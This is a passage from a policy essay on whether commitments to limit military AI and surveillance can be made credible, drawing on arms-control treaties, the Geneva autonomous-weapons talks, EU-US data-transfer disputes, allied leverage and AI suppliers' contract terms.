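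Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments than those that had not, even after she controlled for economic conditions. They were also more likely to comply if other countries in their region did. She inferred that they wanted to protect their reputations with investors, who could move their money to a neighboring country that complied.

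Jana von Stein (2005) objected that the IMF encouraged members to accept the rule only once they had removed their restrictions. In her reanalysis, she jointly modeled whether a state accepted Article VIII and whether it then restricted payments. She allowed unmeasured causes, which might include a government's private enthusiasm for open markets, to influence both decisions. With those causes taken into account, the promise seemed to have little effect, and von Stein concluded that the treaty had mostly screened states and done little to constrain them.

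Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year that a treaty can do both. They matched states that had accepted the rule with similar states that had not, and still found that acceptance made restrictions less likely. The dispute is hard to settle because matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure, while von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about those they can't.

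Even a treaty that only screens, attracting governments that would have complied anyway, can be a signal of the kind Posner and Vermeule described, though only about the government that signed it. The IMF evidence also comes from a setting where violations are easy to detect, because importers notice at once when a government blocks their payments. No comparable group would notice a government breaking its commitments on military AI.

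### A ban without inspectors and a ban with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, but it expanded its secret biological weapons program around the time it joined. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American officials suspected the laboratory but could not prove it. Proof came only after the Cold War, when a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson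 found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Britain and the United States raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cooperation they wanted on other matters. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological sites. This is a discouraging answer to Iklé's question about what follows detection, because the Soviet Union had cheated for more than a decade, far longer than the six years in the example above, and Russia faced very few consequences.

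(President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the United States was not giving up a working arsenal in exchange.)

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and the factories that handle dangerous chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, but none has done so.

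Inspectors are much better at confirming what a state declares than at finding what it hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and less than six months later a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England.

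The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because its inspectors had large, durable objects to count. A stockpile of nerve gas fills bunkers, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a frozen sample and destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological treaty, arguing that it would expose commercial and defense secrets without catching cheaters. Governments can make the same objection to inspections of military software.

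### Leaving when the threat grows

The landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008 ban weapons that keep killing civilians after a war. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which don't explode on landing. Both treaties let a member leave on six months' notice, and five countries near Russia have done so.

| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
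| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 6, 2024 | March 6, 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

In July 2025, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the landmine treaty rather than withdrawing, because a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

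The governments gave similar reasons for leaving. In March 2025, the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Lithuanian officials made the same case for cluster munitions, pointing out that Russia used them. Russia has joined neither treaty. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in both, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable.

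Swissinfo counts the landmine withdrawals among several recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. The withdrawals fit von Stein's view fairly well, since these states kept the promise while they felt safe and dropped it when the weapon became valuable again. But the treaty did affect how they left. All five withdrew publicly, after parliamentary votes, and their neighbors had six months' warning. Finland had also destroyed more than a million mines, and leaving the treaty did not restore them.

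The rule against leaving during a war may have hastened the withdrawals, since it gives governments a reason to leave before a war, even if the war never comes. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same rule, the members most at risk of war would probably leave early, but without the rule they could leave just as the limit began to matter.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980s treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. At the 2021 review conference, opposition from Russia and the United States helped prevent an agreement, according to Amnesty International UK.

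The talks have produced some agreement. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that states accept that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Support has also grown for banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulating the rest.

States still disagree about what to regulate. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most others feared that this would leave out weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, to exclude ordinary guided missiles. Others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the rules too much.

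By 2025, most states favored requiring "context-appropriate human control and judgment". As Bruun and colleagues explain, Austria and Pakistan think the laws of war already imply this requirement, while the United States regards it as useful guidance. The phrase is as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". With no court to settle its meaning, each army would decide for itself how much control its context required.

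The review conference of November 2026 had to decide what to do next. These were the main positions:

| Participants | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control |
| Britain, France, Germany | Negotiate, but leave open whether the result is binding |
| United States | Existing law is enough; talk for five years about a nonbinding text |
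| Russia | No public position beforehand; earlier resistance to binding rules |
| China | Public support for a binding treaty, with likely caution about its own advantages |

The Swiss chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The talks ended on November 21 with an agreement to develop rules within two years, but it did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

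ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. This goes further than discussing what an accord might contain, but it does not limit any country's weapons in the meantime, and any member can still block the result.

Far more countries support a ban than oppose one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution encouraging progress toward negotiations. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, voted against it along with Russia and Israel, and China abstained.

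Supporting a treaty may also restrict China less than it appears to. In a 2018 paper, China said the weapons it wanted to ban had several features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armies want such weapons, and banning them would still allow most autonomous targeting.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the consensus system, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly can also start talks by majority vote. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* notes that many major military powers prefer the Geneva forum because they can block agreement there. A separate treaty could have stronger rules, but the states most likely to field the weapons probably wouldn't join, though it might still influence them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but in 2014 it limited its own use of the mines to the Korean Peninsula.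 It dropped that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022, and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

### Promises without a treaty

Governments that can't agree on a treaty often issue a declaration, which they don't have to ratify and can leave without notice. In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states eventually endorsed. They agreed to review whether weapons are legal, test them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. China and Russia did not endorse it. An early draft also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

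The declaration had no inspectors and depended heavily on American leadership. Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended work on it. The United States did not have to renounce anything, because such a promise can lapse without meetings or pressure on members to report progress.

A separate series of summits, begun by the Netherlands, has had similar trouble. The United States and China declined to sign the 2026 declaration, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government fears that a less careful enemy will exploit its restraint. A written promise removes that fear only if each side can also see what the other does.

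The United States and China have agreed more easily on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Like the nuclear ban in the Senate committee's bill, the statement required them to give up little. It did not define control or mention AI that interprets warnings of an attack, and it included no way to check whether either country complies.

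Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described a narrower promise that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The broader version might require a person to take part in every strike, while under the narrower one a general could order an offensive and let AI choose each target.

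Neither the United States nor China has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on military AI will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, American diplomats were opposing binding rules in Geneva the same week the understanding was reached, and Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. Until the two governments publish a text, the understanding is weak evidence that either will show restraint.

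An earlier agreement between the United States and China may prove more useful. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an autonomous drone attacked a ship by mistake, a working channel would let the drone's owner explain the mistake before the other side retaliated. The agreement would not stop either government from fielding such a drone, but both have a reason to use the channel even if they distrust each other.

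### Inspecting software

Cold War inspectors could count missiles, and satellites could photograph silos. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not, because the difference can be a few lines of code. A crew could change that code after the inspectors left.

Wreckage offers only partial evidence of autonomous targeting. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian drone called the V2U and found a small computer capable of running AI. The computer shows that the drone might have been able to choose targets, but not that it did. A drone that keeps attacking after jammers cut its radio link is more suspicious, but an operator may have selected the target before the link failed, which would not be autonomous targeting as defined here.

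Governments have good reason not to let inspectors read a weapon's code, because someone who knows how the weapon recognizes a tank can work out how to disguise one. Inspectors who did read the code would also need to know that every weapon was running it and would keep running it.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) proposed a way to check conduct without exposing all of a military's secrets:

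1. The military records each attack, including what the operator saw and who authorized it.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the record.
3. The military sends the hash to an international body and keeps the record itself secret.
4. If an attack looks suspicious, the body asks for that one record and checks that it still matches its hash.

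This would stop a government from rewriting a record after an accusation, but not from inventing one beforehand or sending no hash for an attack it hoped nobody would trace. Inspectors could look for missing hashes by comparing the hashes they received with known strikes, but in a large war they might be unable to tell which weapon caused each of thousands of explosions. Even a genuine record of an operator pressing "approve" would not show that he had thought about the decision.

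Under another proposal, a chip in each weapon would report which software the weapon is running. The inspecting state would have to trust the chip even though its rival owns the weapon and can take it apart. The method might work in peacetime for a sample of weapons that inspectors pick at random and seal, but a government could still keep undeclared weapons elsewhere.

Treaty drafters could also avoid the software problem by limiting features that outsiders can observe. They could ban small armed drones designed to hunt people, restrict how long a weapon can stay in the air looking for targets, or keep certain weapons out of cities. Inspectors can measure a fuel tank or a battery more easily than they can assess an operator's judgment. But such rules would also restrict weapons that people fully control, and militaries would resist losing them.

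For now, rivals would probably need years to establish that a state had secretly removed the human step. In the example at the start of this section, a patient government might still comply despite that delay, but a government that expected a war would not.

### States without independent courts

Most of the domestic devices discussed so far need judges who can rule against the government or journalists who can expose it, but China's Communist Party controls the courts and censors the press. Foreign governments can do some of the monitoring instead, and they can threaten to retaliate against a country whatever its system of government.

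The Soviet Union showed that foreign inspection can help hold a government to its promises on weapons. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, it destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, while American inspectors watched. It broke its promise on germ weapons, which foreigners were not checking. The missile treaty's inspections ended in 2001. By American accounts, Russia began flight-testing a banned missile later that decade, and the United States left the treaty over it in 2019. This is weak evidence that ending the inspections mattered, because inspections at declared sites might not have caught the new missile.

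Treaties that rely on a country's own people for enforcement do much less in stable dictatorships. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that human rights treaties had their clearest effects in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship, where citizens had both a reason to use a treaty and some chance of success through lawsuits, protests or pressure on legislators. She found little effect in stable dictatorships. James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely than other dictatorships to join the UN convention against torture, and that they practiced more torture.

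The credibility of a Chinese promise on autonomous weapons would therefore depend almost entirely on how well other countries could detect a breach and respond to it. American promises also have some backing in domestic law, but it is limited because US courts generally won't enforce a treaty unless it was meant to take effect directly as domestic law or Congress has passed a law to implement it.

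### Why surveillance is left out

Reciprocity does not work for limits on domestic surveillance. If China fields a new weapon, the United States is in more danger and can respond with its own. But China loses nothing when the Pentagon searches Americans' location records, and it would not punish the Pentagon by searching Chinese citizens' records in response. Foreign governments therefore have little reason to ask for a limit on these searches or to give anything up for one.

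The weapons talks also have the wrong scope. The Geneva convention covers weapons used in armed conflict, and a database search is not a weapon and usually isn't part of a war. The UN's broader consultations in New York in 2025 still dealt with force rather than searches, though many states welcomed the chance to discuss autonomous weapons in policing, according to Bruun and colleagues.

Human rights law comes closer. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, is harder to leave than any of the arms treaties above. It has no exit clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN replied that it could not do so without the consent of every other party.

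Governments that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights can't withdraw from it, but they can ignore it. A committee of experts reviews each member's record and makes recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. In 2014, it urged the United States to bring NSA surveillance into line with the covenant. The United States ratified the covenant on the understanding that Americans could not enforce it directly in court, and it has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Only Europe has an international court that regularly rules on surveillance.

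The newest treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, does not cover national defense. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. A military agency that searched data on its own country's citizens to find foreign agents would almost certainly claim the national security exemption.

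## Reputation and foreign partners' leverage

European judges have pushed the United States into restricting its surveillance, without any treaty on the subject, by removing the legal basis for data transfers that American companies needed.

Such transfers are one example of a reputational bond, meaning standing or cooperation that a state would lose if others saw it break its word. Another is a general good name, and a state that loses it may find that strangers trust it less in dealings nobody has yet foreseen. A specific benefit, such as a transfer, is lost when a particular partner decides to withdraw it. Politicians tend to call both "credibility", but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

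### What lenders remember

Government borrowing provides the best evidence that a good reputation is worth money. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz examined three centuries of loans to foreign governments. He argued that lenders learn most from behavior that a government's circumstances don't explain. They learn little from repayment during a boom, because nearly every government repays then. Argentina's national government kept paying its debts through the Depression of the 1930s, while most of Latin America defaulted, and investors came to see it as a safer borrower. Tomz found little evidence that it paid because it feared British trade sanctions.

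Peter Lindert and Peter Morton (1989) concluded that lenders had mostly failed to punish past defaulters. But Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch (2013) measured what creditors lost in 180 debt restructurings between 1970 and 2010, and found that governments that imposed larger losses paid higher interest afterward and waited longer before they could borrow again, a pattern that studies would miss if they treated every default alike.

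Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff (1989) argued on theoretical grounds that the fear of losing its lenders might not make a government repay. A government values foreign loans partly because they help it through bad years. Instead of repaying, it could invest the money abroad and live on the returns in bad years. Losing its lenders would then do it no harm, so they would need a more direct penalty, such as blocking its trade. The argument assumes that a defaulter can find safe investments abroad, but its creditors may try to seize them. Even so, a bad reputation deters a government only if it can't get the same benefits some other way.

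If Tomz is right, a government that promises not to field autonomous weapons would earn the most trust by keeping its word through a war in which those weapons would have helped it. Lenders can see whether a government keeps its word each time a payment falls due, but a promise about military AI may go untested for years.

### What rivals remember

Past conduct seems to matter much less in military crises. *Credibility and War Powers* (Sitaraman 2014) reviews the historical research, most of it on threats. Daryl Press read thousands of pages of government documents from the 1930s and the Cold War. He found that German leaders took British and French threats seriously even though both countries had repeatedly backed down before Hitler. The Germans almost never mentioned those retreats and looked instead at British and French power. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev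 set deadlines for the Western allies to leave West Berlin and let them pass. Western leaders still found each new threat more believable, because the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing.

Jonathan Mercer found something similar in the crises before the First World War. When Germany backed down, its rivals put this down to the situation rather than to German character, and if anything they expected it to stand firm next time.

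These are strong cases because the same governments faced each other over the same issues within a few years, when a record should count most. But Sitaraman notes that statistical studies have mixed findings and that the historical results do not extend to every international issue. Leaders in a crisis study one opponent closely because so much is at stake, while a lender with many borrowers and less information has more reason to rely on a government's record.

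A state's reputation may also be limited to one subject. George Downs and Michael Jones (2002) argued that a state has several reputations, so breaking one kind of agreement need not make partners doubt its word on another. Investors would have little reason to charge the United States more interest because the Pentagon had searched Americans' location records. A rival deciding whether to believe a promise on autonomous targeting would probably look at what American weapons can do and how badly the Pentagon needs them.

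### Whether voters punish a broken promise

A leader who breaks a public commitment can also lose support at home, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. Tomz tested the idea in a 2007 study with 1,127 American adults, who read about one country invading another. In one version the president stayed out, and about 33 percent disapproved. In the other he threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing, and 49 percent disapproved.

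Limits on military AI are promises of restraint, so the more relevant evidence is how voters react when a president breaks such a promise. Jack Levy and colleagues (2015) tested this with a hypothetical president who said he would stay out of a conflict and then entered it. He lost support, though less than one who failed to carry out a threat. People were also more willing to excuse him when he cited new information. A president who fielded a forbidden weapon could probably cite new information too, since only he would have intelligence about a rival's secret program.

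Historians and other political scientists doubt that audience costs restrain leaders much outside surveys. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found that audience costs made a difference in hardly any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) argued that leaders avoid making threats they can't take back, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Researchers also tell every participant in the experiments that the president broke his word, but when an agency secretly searches purchased data, the public isn't told.

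Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans found 55 percent opposed and 26 percent in favor. When Ipsos polled nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries around the end of 2020, about six in ten were opposed.

This opposition weakened in two survey experiments that Michael Horowitz, later a Pentagon official, published in 2016. Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than human operators.

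A government would want to break its promise when a rival has the weapon, soldiers are dying, and the software has improved. Public opposition is likely to be weakest in those same circumstances. Voters may still punish bad results. In an experiment by James Igoe Walsh (2015), people continued to hold political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, although they also blamed its programmers.

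### How Europe won concessions

European Union law lets companies send personal data abroad only if it remains protected there. The easiest legal basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. Companies can then send data there without further permission.

The Commission first approved data transfers to the United States in 2000, under the Safe Harbor arrangement. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, an Austrian law student named Max Schrems complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where intelligence agencies could read it. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the approval in 2015. Washington and the Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, but the court annulled the Commission's approval of it in July 2020. According to eucrim's *EU-US Data Transfers*,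 the judges found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was proportionate and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it.

The court still allowed companies to use standard contractual clauses, privacy terms that the European sender and the American recipient both sign (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). But a European regulator has to stop the transfers if American law prevents the recipient from honoring the clauses. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to the United States.

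By then Washington had made its concessions in an executive order that President Biden signed on October 7, 2022, fulfilling a commitment he had made to the Commission in March (Johnson and Liu, 2022, *What’s in Biden’s Executive Order on Signals Intelligence?*). The motive was largely commercial. The White House valued the economic relationship at $7.1 trillion, and its budget director named "fostering trans-Atlantic data flows" as a benefit of the order (Young, 2022, *Budgetary Impact Analysis for Executive Order*).

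The executive order *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (Biden, 2022) limits how agencies gather intelligence by intercepting communications and other signals. It lists 12 purposes for which they may collect this intelligence and six for which they may use data collected in bulk. It bars them from collecting it to suppress dissent and requires each activity to be necessary and proportionate to an approved intelligence priority.

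He also created a way to complain, which the Federal Register (2022) sets out:

1. A person in Europe complains to a public authority there, which checks the complaint and forwards it. The person does not have to prove that an American agency collected the data.
2. A civil liberties officer under the director of national intelligence investigates and can order a remedy, such as deleting the data.
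3. The person or the agency can appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government, and a special advocate with a security clearance argues for the person's interests.
4. The person learns that the court either found no violation or ordered a remedy, but not which.

Intelligence agencies must obey the court, and the attorney general may dismiss a judge only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. But the president can add new purposes to both lists without publishing them if he thinks publication would endanger national security. Agency heads can also issue classified guidance on what the order covers, and the court must treat that guidance as "authoritative and binding". The executive therefore still interprets part of its own promise, and people in Europe may not be able to read the interpretation.

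The Commission approved transfers again on July 10, 2023, in time to spare Meta from having to stop.

### Where the dispute stands

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the new approval. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), the court judged the facts as they stood in 2023, so it did not consider anything the second Trump administration had done.

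Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent enough.
- An executive order can't create a tribunal "established by law", as European rights law requires.
- American agencies need no outside approval before they collect data in bulk.
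- The president can secretly change the purposes of bulk collection.

The Court of Justice had still not ruled by November 19, 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). More than 3,700 organizations were then using the arrangement. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) notes that the Court of Justice has been more skeptical of American surveillance than the General Court. Schrems's organization, noyb, considers Latombe's case narrow and expects a broader one to do better, according to its *EU-US Data Transfers*. Schrems was drafting the broader case in August but had not filed it by mid-November.

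The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave critics another argument. It removed the protection from dismissal that members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had held, and Europe had relied on the FTC to supervise the companies that receive its data. That day, noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* called on the European Commission to withdraw its approval of the transfer arrangement. A month later Talus (2026), the head of the board of European privacy regulators, asked the Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* to assess whether the arrangement still worked. A Commission official told Duball's conference in November that the assessment was "ongoing" and that the ruling mainly concerned companies rather than surveillance.

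Whether *Slaughter* also undermines the review court is a separate dispute. In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) argue that it does not. They have a stake in the answer because they supported basing the court on executive action before the court existed, but their argument is strong. *Slaughter* limited what Congress can do, whereas here the executive restricted itself. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting the Watergate prosecutor bound the executive for as long as it remained in force.

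A president can thus give an overseer protection that Congress might not be able to impose, but he can also take it away. Christakis and colleagues say repealing the regulation behind the court would require the government to follow a public procedure and give reasons. noyb replies that the court's independence rests on an order that Trump can change at any moment. Both claims can be true. The Commission made its approval conditional on the rules staying in place, so repeal would be legal but would put the transfers at risk.

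That risk may have helped keep Biden's surveillance order in force. In June 2026, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, but the surveillance order was still in force that August. No foreign government had given anything in exchange for the memorandum. This is only one comparison, and Trump may have kept the order because it hardly restrains the agencies.

Europe has also tolerated damage to the order's safeguards that stopped short of repeal. The order encouraged the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review the complaints system every year, but the board lost its quorum in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* reported legal experts' warnings that the firings at the board and the FTC put transfers at risk. The Commission left its approval in place.

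### Whom the concessions protect

The complaint procedure is for people whose data came from Europe or another approved place, so an American at home can't use it for records that never left the country. Eligibility depends on where the data came from rather than on citizenship. Under the order's wording, an American living in Paris might qualify and a German living in Chicago might not.

Europeans can therefore complain without the kind of proof the American plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked. According to the Federal Register text, the order does not alter the rules for Americans. The order's general principles refer to "all persons", but it gives Americans at home no new way to enforce them.

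The United States asked for similar protection in return. The attorney general can open the complaint procedure to a foreign country only if its laws protect Americans' data from that country's intelligence agencies, and can withdraw access immediately if the country stops commercial data transfers. Each side thus bargained only to protect its own people from the other's agencies.

The order also wouldn't stop the Pentagon from buying location data to find everyone at a series of American protests, because such a purchase isn't signals intelligence. A president could amend the order to extend the procedure to Americans and to purchased data. But if a successor removed the extension, Europe would have no legal reason to withhold anything.

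### When a bond holds

The European case shows that a partner's threat can restrain a government only if the partner can see the breach, cares about it, and is willing to withdraw the benefit, even though doing so usually hurts both sides. The loss must also fall on the people who decide whether to break the promise.

The earlier test compared the gain from a breach, G, with p × q × L: the chance of exposure, the chance of a response and the resulting loss. For a benefit that a partner can withdraw, L has parts of its own. Let B be the benefit's total value, s the share that the government can replace from elsewhere, and a the share of the loss that the decision-makers feel. The bond holds if

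p × q × a × (1 − s) × B > G.

In these invented examples, B is 400 and G is 10.

| Situation | p | q | a | s | Expected loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open repeal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25 | Holds |
| Secret breach | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Fails |
| Partner can't afford to withdraw | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 | Fails |
| Good substitutes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 5 | Fails |
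| Loss falls on other people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | Fails |

Because the factors multiply, one weak factor can make even a valuable bond ineffective. Europe has fairly good leverage against open repeal, since Washington would have to publish the change and large American companies would complain to the White House at once. Contractual clauses raise s only partly, because the transfers made under them also rely on the protections in Biden's order. Europe has less leverage against a secret breach, because European judges examine American law but can't see what analysts do, and the review court gives complainants an uninformative standard answer.

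The Court of Justice makes the threat believable. The Commission has approved transfers three times and is defending the latest approval, because European businesses also depend on them. If the Commission alone decided, q would be close to zero. But a private citizen can start a case, and the judges don't answer to the businesses that would suffer. In that respect they resemble Rogoff's central banker.

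### Allies' conditions on strikes

Allies could try to attach similar conditions to the intelligence they share or the use of their military bases. None appears to have publicly refused to cooperate because a weapon was autonomous, but several have set conditions on how partners use force.

After an American drone killed a German citizen in Pakistan in October 2010, Germany's interior ministry reportedly told its domestic intelligence service to stop passing on data that could reveal a suspect's current location. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the report. That autumn, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they sometimes withheld information from the United States and were watching for human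 rights violations.

These partners saw the conduct, cared about it and were willing to act. But the boat strikes continued, presumably because American aircraft and other sources could find the boats without British help. An ally has more leverage if it controls something hard to replace, such as a base in the right place.

To use its leverage, a host government has to know what its partner is doing on its territory. The United States had assured Britain that it was not moving terrorism suspects through Diego Garcia, a British island with an American base. In 2008 the United States admitted that two flights carrying detainees had landed there in 2002. The British government had repeated the false assurance to parliament for years, and it did not close the base. A government that missed those flights would have little chance of noticing a software setting on a drone.

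In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand the next year and restricted intelligence sharing, but neither country changed its policy. An ally that demanded to know whether an American drone could attack without an operator's approval might meet a similar refusal, and most American allies depend on the United States more than New Zealand did.

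The United States showed how much that dependence matters in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. The same month, NATO bought a version of Maven for its headquarters, so allies that object to how the Pentagon uses such software may now rely on it themselves.

A court could give an ally more leverage, as the Court of Justice did over data. Yemeni relatives of people killed by a drone strike sued Germany because the US air base at Ramstein relays signals for American drones. In July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected their claim, but it accepted that Germany may have a duty to protect people abroad if its territory plays a sufficient part and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. A future plaintiff might try this argument against autonomous targeting.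 But drones need Ramstein's relay mainly because people control them remotely. A drone that chooses its own targets needs the relay less, so autonomy would reduce Germany's leverage as well as human control.

Allies can best see how a partner uses military AI during joint operations. In coalition air campaigns, each country usually has a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse to let its forces take part in a strike. The officer sits with the planners and can review a proposed target beforehand. A government could instruct its officer to refuse any strike for which no person had selected the target. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no particular target to review, so the officer would have to approve or refuse the weapon, the area and the time instead. A refusal would also cover only that country's own aircraft, intelligence and bases, so the United States could still carry out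 the strike alone.

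## Contract terms set by AI suppliers

Companies that supply AI to armed forces can also set conditions on its use and threaten to stop supplying it. The Pentagon gets its most capable language models from a handful of private firms, so losing one of those suppliers could hurt it more than an ally's objection would.

### What a supplier can hold over a customer

A supplier normally starts with a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do with the product. If the customer breaks the policy, the supplier has a legal reason to stop service, even if the forbidden use was lawful.

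A supplier's other means of control depend on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can read the customer's questions, block some of them, change the model or close the account. If the supplier hands over a copy that runs on the customer's network, the supplier can't see how the customer uses the model unless the contract allows inspections. The customer could even keep running the copy after the supplier canceled the contract, though without newer versions.

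If the federal government breaks a contract with an AI supplier, the supplier can generally win money in court, but not an order forcing the government to comply. The people a usage policy protects usually can't sue over a breach, because they didn't sign the contract. A supplier therefore depends mainly on its threat to stop service.

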